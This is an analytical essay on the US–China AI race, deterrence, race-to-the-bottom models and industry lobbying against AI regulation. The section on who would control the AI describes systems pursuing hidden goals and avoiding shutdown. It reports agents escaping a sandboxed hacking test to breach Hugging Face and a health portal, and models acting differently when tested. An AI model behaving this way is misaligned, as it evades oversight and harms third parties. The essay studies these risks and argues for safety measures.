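Even very good coding agents may speed up research less than one might expect. If AI takes over a share *f* of the work and does it *k* times faster, the whole project speeds up by this factor:

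speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/k)

If coding is half of the research work and AI does it ten times faster, research goes 1.8 times faster. Even instant coding would only double the speed. If AI did 95 per cent of the work a hundred times faster, research would go about 17 times faster. So a dramatic acceleration requires AI to take over nearly everything, including the choice of experiments. Running the experiments would still take time on scarce chips, unless AI finds ways to learn more from fewer experiments.

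Researchers' impressions are a poor guide to how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks, with AI allowed on about half of them, chosen at random. They took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI but believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools are much better now, so the trial is weak evidence of their effect today, but it is still a reason to want measurements rather than estimates from the laboratories. The amount of code AI writes does not measure how quickly the next model improves.

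Bostrom's fast scenario requires each generation of AI to shorten the time needed to develop the next. Suppose the first generation takes 12 months to develop, and each one halves the time needed for the next. The later ones take 6 months, 3 months and so on, so any number of generations would fit within 24 months. But if each improvement is also twice as hard to find as the last, the two effects cancel out and every generation takes 12 months. The philosopher David Thorstad, among others, doubts the fast scenario partly because good ideas tend to get harder to find.

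In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, more than half of those who answered the question saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. They are experts on today's AI, but nobody has experience of the situation they were asked to predict.

### How months could become years

Suppose the leading country's research becomes ten times faster seven months before its rival's does. In those seven months, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in nearly six years at the old pace. That could be a huge advantage, but it may not last, because the rival's research also speeds up when it reaches the same point. If the rival follows the same path, it will remain seven months behind.

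Amadori and colleagues describe the doctrine as holding that any gap could only grow once AI does the research. The gap in ability does grow if progress keeps accelerating, but the gap in time grows only if the rival moves more slowly at each stage. China's shortage of chips makes that plausible. If the gap in time doesn't grow, the leader has only a few months to use its advantage before its rival can match it. The gap in time has stayed fairly steady since 2023, though AI has done much of AI research for only a small part of that period.

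In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman conclude that superhuman AI would give its first developer a decisive military advantage only if it brought a very rapid or sudden leap. If progress were gradual, other countries would see where it was heading and have time to build their own AI or interfere with the leader's.

A rival can also close the gap by copying. Aschenbrenner worried about this and expected "key AGI breakthroughs" to leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). That period ended in June 2026. OpenAI was reportedly hacked in 2023, and in 2024 American prosecutors accused a Chinese national of stealing AI secrets from Google. Chinese developers have also trained models on the outputs of American ones. None of this shows that China obtained the breakthroughs he had in mind,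 and if China did obtain them, they have not been enough to close the gap. His forecast is hard to check because successful spying stays secret.

Stealing a finished model would matter more than stealing an idea. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, from Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner points out that a country with a stolen copy of an automated AI researcher could start accelerating its own AI research at once. But it would need chips to run the copy. The United States has about five times as much high-end computing power as China, so an American laboratory could run far more copies. Theft would therefore shorten the American lead but not necessarily end it.

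### Nuclear weapons as a limit on dominance

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had dug in, but the American-led coalition had precision weapons, early stealth aircraft and better sensors, a lead he puts at 20 to 30 years. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost over 3,000 tanks and between 20,000 and 50,000 people. Aschenbrenner argues that if superhuman AI could pack decades of military research into a few years, a lead of one to three years would be just as decisive.

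But China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, which Iraq did not. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, bases his reply on this in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without defeating its army first. That is why North Korea is safe from invasion despite its tiny economy and a population 7 per cent of America's. The United States has thousands more warheads but has been unable to make North Korea give up its own.

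To dominate a nuclear-armed rival, a country would need to destroy the rival's nuclear forces in a first strike or build a nearly perfect defence. Aschenbrenner thinks superhuman AI would make both possible. Fearon answers that the rival can respond in many ways, most of which do not require superhuman AI.

| Possible threat to a nuclear deterrent | Fearon's countermeasures |
|---|---|
| Better sensors find submarines and mobile launchers | Decoys, hidden stocks of weapons, bombers in the air, and submarines in large lakes out of reach of enemy ships |
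| Robot factories build thousands of interceptors for every missile | Missiles that change course unpredictably, underwater drones, and bombs smuggled into the enemy's cities |
| Superhuman hackers disable command systems | Stricter separation from outside networks, encryption and printed code tables |

A first strike would also have to work the first time, since nobody can rehearse it. Suppose a rival has 100 well-hidden weapons and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only a 37 per cent chance of destroying all 100. At 99.9 per cent for each weapon, that rises to about 90 per cent, which still leaves a one-in-ten risk of losing at least one city. In reality failures would be linked, so a single flaw in the plan could spare dozens of weapons.

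Fearon makes one large exception. If AI could control people's minds, it could control the officers who launch the missiles. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in June 2026 that current AI beat champion debaters at changing people's minds. But that is very far from getting a submarine crew to disobey orders.

Rendall and colleagues are not reassured. They argue that a threat isn't unlikely just because it is hard to imagine, and that people trying to work out how superhuman AI might disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas trying to work out how humans could defeat them. Fearon anticipates this kind of reply. He says people can't usefully discuss policy if they may credit AI with any power that physics allows. He also says it would make no sense to race for such powers, because nobody could trust even their own government with them.

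Fearon makes a strong case against a quick and safe conquest of China or the United States, because much of the deterrent he describes already exists. His case is weaker on timing. Hiding more weapons or redesigning command systems takes years, and a rapid acceleration in AI progress might give the weaker side only months. He accepts that AI could make a first strike somewhat more likely to succeed, that the resulting arms race would be dangerous, and that AI could help a country win battles over territory its opponent would not risk nuclear war to defend. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, so superhuman AI could give its owner great power over them even if Beijing and Washington could still deter each other.

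### Economic power and the time it takes to spread AI

A country might dominate by growing rich, which Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes as an alternative to a single wonder weapon. Aschenbrenner thinks fully automated research and robot labour might produce growth of tens of per cent a year. If two economies started at the same size and one grew by 30 per cent a year and the other by 3 per cent, the first would be about ten times larger after a decade.

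Fearon replies that such wealth would not let a country invade a nuclear-armed rival. But that is a narrow test of dominance, because a country with ten times the output of everyone else could buy allies, set the terms of trade and outproduce any rival in ordinary weapons. The more serious objection is that growth on this scale may come too slowly for the first developer to enjoy it alone.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding concludes from earlier industrial revolutions that countries rose more by spreading a new technology throughout their economies than by inventing it first or leading the most glamorous new industry. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead by applying machine tools and standard parts across many industries, helped by its many practical engineers. If AI follows this pattern, the country with the best laboratory could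 lose to one with better-trained workers and firms more willing to adopt the technology.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish inventing new AI methods from building products, getting people to use them and reorganising work around them. Each stage has its own delays. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity, because owners first had to redesign buildings and production lines laid out around a central steam engine. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades too, especially where mistakes can kill people.

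Armies have the same problem. Fearon imagines AI inventing a brilliant way to use drone swarms. Somebody would still have to build the factories, train the units and settle thousands of small disputes between people with different interests. He thinks the biggest military gains may go to the country that best uses AI to make its arms industry more efficient, which is partly a matter of politics.

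Aschenbrenner's best answer is that superhuman AI could do much of this work itself, by designing the factories and running the robots that build them, which might shorten the delays a great deal. But existing factories would have to make the first robots, and better plans do not speed up the supply of metal, power lines or permits. Software avoids many of these limits, since a country can copy a hacking program in seconds. Any sudden advantage from the first superhuman AI would therefore most likely be in cyberattack. Fearon says the damage from a cyberattack on a nuclear command system would probably be temporary, so the attacker would have to follow it up with force or overthrow the government.

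### What the rival might do first

The rival could also attack before the leader builds superhuman AI. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an essay that collects the arguments on both sides, starts from the premise that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superhuman AI, either because the Communist Party would fall or because China would cease to be a great power. Whether Chinese leaders believe this matters more than whether it would happen.

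Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who uses the dominance claim to justify a race has to take this danger seriously. If superhuman AI really would let America disarm China, then China has every reason to stop the project, perhaps with a limited attack on data centres and chip factories. They see three ways in which America could race without a serious risk of war:

- Its rivals might not understand what superhuman AI could do. But then they would not be racing, and America would have less reason to race.
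- It might keep its progress secret. But a large AI project needs power stations, chips and thousands of workers, which are hard to hide.
- Its rivals might think they could win. But then the race would be very close, and America would have no time to spare for safety.

They add a dilemma about spying. If China can steal American research, it can keep up, and the race gains America little. If American security is good enough to stop the theft, an attack becomes more tempting. (The original Manhattan Project did not manage to keep its secrets from the Soviet Union.)

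Rendall and colleagues think preventive war is possible but see several reasons it may not happen. Politicians may dismiss superhuman AI as science fiction until it exists. An attack might not destroy the programme. Risking nuclear war over something that looks like a commercial data centre would also be strange. But they also point out that American leaders risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. President Kennedy put the chance of war in that crisis at between one in three and even. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war between the United States and China.

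Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hoped that the threat of sabotage would keep the peace, an arrangement they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each side would hold back from a bid for dominance because it knew the other could disrupt the attempt, first by hacking and, as a last resort, by bombing. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a researcher at the RAND Corporation, calls the threat unconvincing. It argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. It also argues that neither could be sure how far the other had progressed, and that there is no obvious point at which to strike.

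A successful attack is less likely for these reasons, but the situation is still not safe. In another chapter of the Perry World House volume, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage notes that the superpowers had many years to work out stable nuclear deterrence, but the position in AI could change within weeks. A government that believed it was about to lose everything might attack on poor information.

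### Who would control the AI

The dominance claim also assumes that the country that builds superhuman AI will control it. Developers train AI by rewarding the behaviour they want, but this does not tell them what goals the system has learned. A system might behave well in training because it has the intended goal, or because good behaviour served another goal. In the second case, it might act very differently once it is powerful. It could harm people without hating them, since almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and no risk of being switched off.

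Rendall and colleagues point to current systems that knowingly break rules to obtain a reward. In July 2026, for example, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a supposedly isolated test of hacking skills and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR investigated and thought the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the test was scored. Models can also often detect tests and sometimes behave differently during them, which makes it harder to check a system before it is in use. These systems are much less capable than superhuman AI, and people did regain control. The incident is evidence that developers cannot yet reliably keep capable systems within their instructions, but it does not show how hard that will be later.

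Researchers disagree widely about how much risk AI that seeks power for itself poses to human survival. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that this risk is large or that it doesn't exist.

Katzke and Futerman leave this question open, but argue that the risk is greater if the dominance claim is true. An AI strong enough to defeat every other army would be catastrophic for its own country if it escaped control. The claim is also most plausible if AI improves extremely fast, which is when engineers would have the least time to check whether their safety methods still worked. Anyone who expects a leap sudden enough to bring dominance should therefore worry more than most about losing control.

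Aschenbrenner agrees that the danger is serious but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that a country with a two-year lead could stop for six months to make its AI safer and still be ahead, which would be impossible with a two-month lead. This is a reasonable argument for wanting a long lead, but a country only benefits if it is willing to use the lead for safety. The plan also depends on China waiting peacefully while America pulls two years ahead, and Katzke and Futerman's argument about preventive attack is a reason to doubt that China would.

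Even an obedient AI would serve whoever gave it orders, which might be one company, one official or a small part of the security services. Katzke and Futerman argue that a system capable of overpowering foreign armies would also make a coup at home much easier. If so, "American dominance" could mean a few Americans dominating everyone else. Aschenbrenner fears the same thing from a Chinese dictator with robot police. He trusts American institutions to prevent it, but they have never had to restrain anyone with that much power.

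### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used a simple mathematical model to study how competition affects safety. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The model uses these symbols:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
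- *μ* measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When it is high, a team gains little by cutting corners.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 (a team does not care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*.

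In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams choose the same level of safety, so each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Now suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to the team, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But if it was going to win anyway, its AI is now slightly more dangerous, and this costs it ε/*n*. Teams have no reason to change their safety level when the gain equals the cost, which happens when

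s = μ / (ne)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, *s* is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With half as much enmity, *s* is 1 and there is no disaster. Adding teams increases the risk. With five teams and full enmity, *s* is only 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams have more information. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams with μ = 1:

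| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full enmity (e = 1) | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Half enmity (e = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In this model, the race is more dangerous when the teams know more than when they know nothing. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate, and a leader takes risks when it knows its rival is close. This goes against the usual hope that two countries will behave more sensibly if each can see what the other is doing, although the model gives them no way to use that information to reach an agreement.

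When everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team and *e* is the enmity between teams. A longer lead makes the leader more careful, as Aschenbrenner says. But halving the enmity raises safety as much as doubling the lead, and it does not require anyone to win.

The paper acknowledges that real teams would have uncertain information, different levels of enmity and time to react to one another. The model also leaves out other things that matter for the United States and China. Its teams cannot steal, attack or sign a treaty. They also cannot make progress through safety work, although a real company may find that customers want a reliable product. The model assumes that a disaster harms every team equally and that the first AI decides everything. It therefore shows what would follow if something close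 to the dominance claim were true. It provides no evidence for that claim, and its percentages are not forecasts.

Katzke and Futerman use a different model, in which two countries simply decide whether to race or hold back. They give illustrative values to the outcomes for each country:

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. Each country does best if both hold back, but if one expects the other to race, it should race too. On these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will hold back too. The threshold is low because Katzke and Futerman count racing alone as almost as bad as racing together. They think the winner would face a high risk of war, losing control of its AI and losing its democracy.

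Someone who thinks those risks are small would value winning much more. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 2, each country would do better by racing, whatever the other did, and both would end up with 1 instead of 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust alone would not solve it, because each side would gain by breaking an agreement even if it were sure the other would keep it. The two countries would need a way to detect cheating early and penalize it.

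## From 2024: How the race argument has been used against regulation

Katzke and Futerman's models treat each country as a single player choosing whether to race. In Washington, the choice results from arguments between companies, lobbyists, officials and members of Congress. People who bring up China usually want a particular bill passed or stopped. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 Transformer article on the lobbying, quotes the China specialist Samm Sacks, who calls this an open secret: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

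### Competition and privacy bills

In 2023 the AI Now Institute described how the race argument was used against antitrust law, against privacy law, and in favour of public money for AI. One of its examples concerns a group of antitrust bills from 2021, which the Computer & Communications Industry Association called a threat to national security in a published paper. The association, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, objected that one bill would restrict mergers by American companies but not by foreign rivals, and that another would make American companies share data with other firms, including foreign ones. Twelve former senior defence officials made a similar case in a letter. Politico later found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to large technology companies.

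The Biden administration rejected this reasoning in its July 2021 order on competition, saying that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition, not tolerance of monopolies at home. Beijing had just fined Alibaba for abusing its market power, which made it harder to argue that China was protecting its giants while America attacked its own. Still, none of the main bills reached a vote of the full House or Senate. The companies had lobbied against them on many grounds, so it is hard to say how much the argument about China contributed.

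The American Data Privacy and Protection Act also failed. A House committee approved it by 53 votes to 2 in July 2022. Two months later, Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce criticised it in an article that invoked the race with China. The bill stalled largely because California's leaders did not want a federal law to override their own.

### California's SB 1047

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers test their most powerful models, those that cost more than $100 million to train, for safety before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests heavily in AI, paid for a website that told Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". According to Transformer, the firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen had already argued in an essay against AI safety regulation that the greatest risk of AI was Chinese global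 dominance. AI companies disagreed about the bill, and Anthropic, which also warns about China, said the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly that it selected models by their size and cost, with too little regard for how people used them. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

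The China argument against SB 1047 was strongest on open-weight models. If the bill had made American companies afraid to publish them, software developers might have turned to Chinese ones. SB 1047 never took effect, but OpenRouter figures for December 2026 show that many developers turned to Chinese models anyway. Price is a more likely explanation than Californian safety law.

### What companies asked for in 2025

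In early 2025 the Trump administration invited advice on its planned AI Action Plan. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a law article by a professor at Peking University, quotes the replies from three leading developers.

| Company | How it described the contest | Some of its requests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Chinese Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030" | Voluntary partnership with the federal government, and relief from state AI laws |
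| Google | A "global AI competition" whose outcome depends on policy | A federal law that overrides state laws on frontier models |
| Anthropic | China is building powerful AI with civilian and military uses | Fewer barriers to rapid deployment, more energy, and government capacity to assess powerful models |

OpenAI's March 2025 submission mentioned China more than 30 times, including in every policy proposal, according to Transformer. It asked the government to protect developers' freedom to train on copyrighted works under fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. OpenAI warned that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers had unlimited access to data and American developers lost fair use.

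The copyright argument is better than the privacy claim, at least for language models. Books and news made up 40 per cent of Chinchilla's training data, and most of that was probably under copyright. A court ruling against fair use could therefore affect much more of the training data than an American privacy law would. China's 2023 rules on generative AI also require developers to respect intellectual property, but an American author would have trouble enforcing them.

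However, developers that lost fair use might still get the data by paying for it. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books, which is small compared with what the leading developers raise from investors. Paying would be harder for small developers and universities, which cannot raise that much money.

The AI Action Plan did not include the copyright rule OpenAI wanted. President Trump took OpenAI's side when he presented the plan in July 2025, saying that developers could not be expected to pay for every article used to train their models and that China did not pay. But he left the legal question to the courts. In June, a federal judge had ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that keeping pirated copies was not.

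### The AI Action Plan

The plan begins by saying that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. It calls for less regulation, faster permits for data centres, and more government purchases of AI, especially by the military. It also discourages state regulation by telling federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding funding. However, it also calls for the government to test frontier models for national security risks.

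In 2025 the administration kept the language of a race for "dominance", but some of its leading advisers rejected the premise that had made the race so urgent. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, who was then in charge of the administration's AI policy, said that winning meant having the world run on American technology rather than Chinese. That is a contest for market share, which does not necessarily require being first to superhuman AI, and a country that falls behind can still catch up.

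Anthropic and Nvidia both invoked the race with China to argue for opposite policies on chips. Anthropic wanted tighter export controls so that China could not build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which sells the chips, called the controls misguided and said that America wins by sharing its technology. Each position suited the company's business, since export controls hinder Anthropic's competitors and reduce Nvidia's customer base. Those interests do not make either company wrong, but the disagreement shows that wanting to beat China does not determine which chip policy is right.

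### Overriding state laws

The House of Representatives voted in May 2025 to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the AI race to China. Senator Ted Cruz, who held hearings on the race that month, said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to adopt "European-style regulations". The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race. Its chief executive said a patchwork of state laws would let China surge ahead.

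In July the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Many Republican state officials had opposed it because it would have blocked their own laws on matters such as child safety and faked images. In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order instead, directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband funding, though an executive order cannot repeal a state law.

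Companies reasonably complain about having to follow dozens of different laws. A single national standard, even a strict one, would solve that problem. The moratorium would have removed state rules without replacing them with a federal one, which went well beyond what was needed to address the complaint.

The industry also used the argument in elections. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million. It promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, but that result is weak evidence of what voters thought of AI regulation, since both parties had candidates on each side of the issue.

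### A warning about government data

In March 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to share unclassified data with one another. The stated purpose was to reduce fraud and waste, not to train AI. But that July, Aaronson and Moreno argued in *Taking the Wrong Lesson from China's AI Strategy* that the United States was copying a Chinese mistake in the name of AI leadership.

The mistake they have in mind dates from 2014, when Beijing announced that government agencies would share data about citizens and companies. It planned to score their creditworthiness and nudge people towards state-approved "moral values". According to Aaronson and Moreno, observers found mixed results and that the scheme also produced corruption and distrust.

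They think a single American dataset would be easier to steal than records scattered across many agencies. Officials could also use it to profile people they disliked, and a company with access would gain an advantage over competitors. The *New York Times* and the *New Republic* had reported that the White House chose the data company Palantir to build the system, which Palantir denied.

Aaronson and Moreno also expect that people who fear misuse of their data will lie or stop providing it, so a government that collects data more aggressively could end up with worse data. The article offers no evidence that Americans have begun to lie or withhold data for this reason. Farrell, Newman and Wallace make a similar argument about autocracies, but in their account officials, not citizens, make the data unreliable. A month after Trump's order, his administration restricted foreign adversaries' access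 to large collections of Americans' health, location and financial data, so it evidently accepted that pooling such data can be dangerous.

### The "dangerous fiction" critique

In 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, called the idea of a race towards decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". He and three co-authors have since developed the argument in a longer paper, which one of the co-authors summarises in Transformer's article. They trace how American technology companies used the idea of a race to obtain military contracts, export controls and lighter regulation, and argue that the idea misrepresents what China is doing.

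In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned people in American intelligence about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars in public money to compete. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

China's AI+ Initiative does not mention AGI, and the government has not pooled the country's computing power. The Five-Year Plan adopted in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. China's main economic planning body compares AI to the steam engine and electricity, technologies that spread gradually through an economy. Chinese scientists also disagree more than Silicon Valley does about how to build AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads a state-backed institute in Beijing, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao think that AGI would need a body to act in the physical world and that making language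 models larger would not be enough.

One reply to the critique is that people who profit from a belief can still be right about it, and not everyone who holds this one sells AI. Some of the officials behind the 2022 chip controls came from research centres, and one of them, Jason Matheny, had earlier studied threats to human survival at Oxford. The critics have connections too. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also financed two of the research centres that the article credits with shaping Biden's policy, as the article discloses.

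Chinese companies' ambitions also weaken the idea that the race exists only in Western minds. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI, and companies can race without a government organising it. Transformer's article answers that these companies invest a fraction of what Western laboratories spend, and compares the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu had raised with Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI. That comparison is already dated, because DeepSeek alone raised over $23 billion in 2026, some of it from the state, though American companies still spend far more.

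Military competition is real too. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the Chinese army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. In September 2026 the United States announced a new military command for autonomous warfare. Xi Jinping also spoke of strategic rivalry in 2018, when he told the Politburo to "occupy the high ground" in core AI technologies, and the Chinese computer scientist Gao Wen has called AI a "strategic commanding height" in the competition between major powers.

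But armies can compete over drones, targeting and planning without either country trying to build superhuman AI. The critique is therefore convincing about Beijing's published plans and less convincing about Chinese companies. It does little to show that military rivalry is imaginary. Even if the critics are partly wrong, their warning holds that if each country acts on the belief that the other is racing for total dominance, the belief can become true. Sacks was in Shanghai when Washington published the AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said that the plan's opening line made things much harder for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

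### Whether loosening rules makes a country safer

Abiri asks whether weakening oversight would help a country that believes it is in an AI race, leaving aside whether the race is real. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that it would help, and says this idea depends on three assumptions: that faster development produces a lasting lead, that regulation slows developers substantially, and that the extra speed improves national security more than the lost oversight harms it.

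Abiri argues against the idea of a lasting lead by citing the performance gap between American and Chinese models, which fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the gap measured in months has not closed in the same way. A more modest version of his conclusion still holds, since years of heavy spending and light regulation have not made the American lead much longer.

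He bases his claim that good regulation often helps innovation partly on research into environmental rules. Some economists argue that such rules push companies to find better methods, which can repay part or all of the cost of compliance. A review of the evidence found generally small effects on competitiveness. This suggests that regulation need not be ruinous, but the studies of the GDPR found real costs, especially for small firms. A requirement to test a few very expensive models is also different from a privacy law that covers every shop and app, so the second assumption has to be judged rule by rule.

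Abiri's security argument is stronger. In the near term, he argues, weaker oversight leaves a country more exposed to hacking and AI-generated propaganda. Later, AI could help small groups make biological weapons if nobody checks models before release or screens orders for synthetic DNA. In the long term, competition could lead companies to deploy AGI they cannot control. A lead over China does not protect Americans from any of these risks if the dangerous system is American or if a copy of it leaks.

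In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had also breached a government health data portal. China's position in the race had nothing to do with either failure. It is uncertain whether regulation would have prevented them, but safety testing is meant to catch this kind of harm.

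The article's title suggests that both countries lose when both deregulate. If Abiri is right, though, weak oversight would harm the country that adopts it, so the United States should keep good safeguards even if China drops its own. This differs from the dilemmas in Katzke and Futerman's models. The case is harder for a rule that slows a developer down and mostly benefits other countries. An agreement would help there, because neither side wants to accept the slowdown alone. Teams in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model also cut safety because of what their rivals might do.

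Abiri sees a similar pattern in Beijing, though he notes that the evidence is more circumstantial because Chinese officials deliberate in private. The draft of China's 2023 rules on generative AI would have required every service to have a licence and its output to be true. The final version dropped both requirements but kept the political controls and security assessments. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang thinks China's lenient approach may give its companies a short-term advantage. Americans therefore have some basis for saying that China is loosening its rules to compete, and Chinese officials can cite the AI Action Plan to make the same claim about America.

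### Pacing and Trump's refusal

Dario Amodei's position changed as AI advanced. In July 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that an American pause would only hand power "to adversaries who do not share our values". In September 2026 he argued for slowing frontier AI development, with outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between governments. He still used the race argument, but to limit the slowdown, arguing that American companies could slow down by no more than their lead over Chinese ones.

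On current estimates, that allows a delay of about seven months. A longer delay may be possible, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models, so an American slowdown might slow them too. The November rule on renting chips abroad could also lengthen the lead, leaving more time for safety work.

Trump was unwilling to slow AI development. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. Afterwards he said he would accept "reasonable" rules, but not if they destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". He added that he and Xi both wanted moderate regulation for safety. He also told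 reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026).

"SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's current name for AI of every kind. The remark could therefore be about superhuman AI, or about chatbots and data centres. This usage makes an ordinary commercial lead sound like the decisive advantage in Bostrom's theory.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also argued for speed on safety grounds, saying that Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks and that America's best defence was for its own laboratories to stay at the frontier. Stronger models can help defenders find and fix weaknesses before attackers do. But the events at Hugging Face showed that American models can also be a source of attacks, so his argument supports building good defences more clearly than releasing ever stronger models without delay.

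Alexandr Wang's views had changed too. In January 2025, as head of the data company Scale AI, he bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". In November 2026, as Meta's chief AI officer, he wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of AI a thousand times smarter than people. The Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari shared his essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development.

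### What the US–China dialogue has produced

Despite Trump's refusal to slow down, the US and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to talk about the dangers. After Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, with another exchange due by November. Beijing published nearly the same text but called it an AI dialogue; *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

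On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, a week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

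Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". This goes further than the November 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

But the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA. The Chinese account said the two countries should prevent AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, but did not mention limits on military systems. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that it is unclear what human involvement means. A commander might have to approve each strike, or only the operation as a whole, which could leave the software to choose hundreds of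 targets. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

By late November, the dialogue's public results were a planned alert channel, a promise of more cooperation and an unwritten understanding about military AI. The governments had not published any shared testing standard or limit on AI development. Their statements did not make clear whether officials had held the promised November exchange separately from the leaders' meeting.

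These are small results, but an alert channel could be useful. If one country's AI agent accidentally shut down a hospital in the other, a prompt explanation might stop the victim from treating it as an attack. Paul Triolo told VOA that each government would first need to make its large AI companies report serious incidents at home, and that the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. So even an alert channel would require some of the regulation that companies have resisted by citing the race with China.

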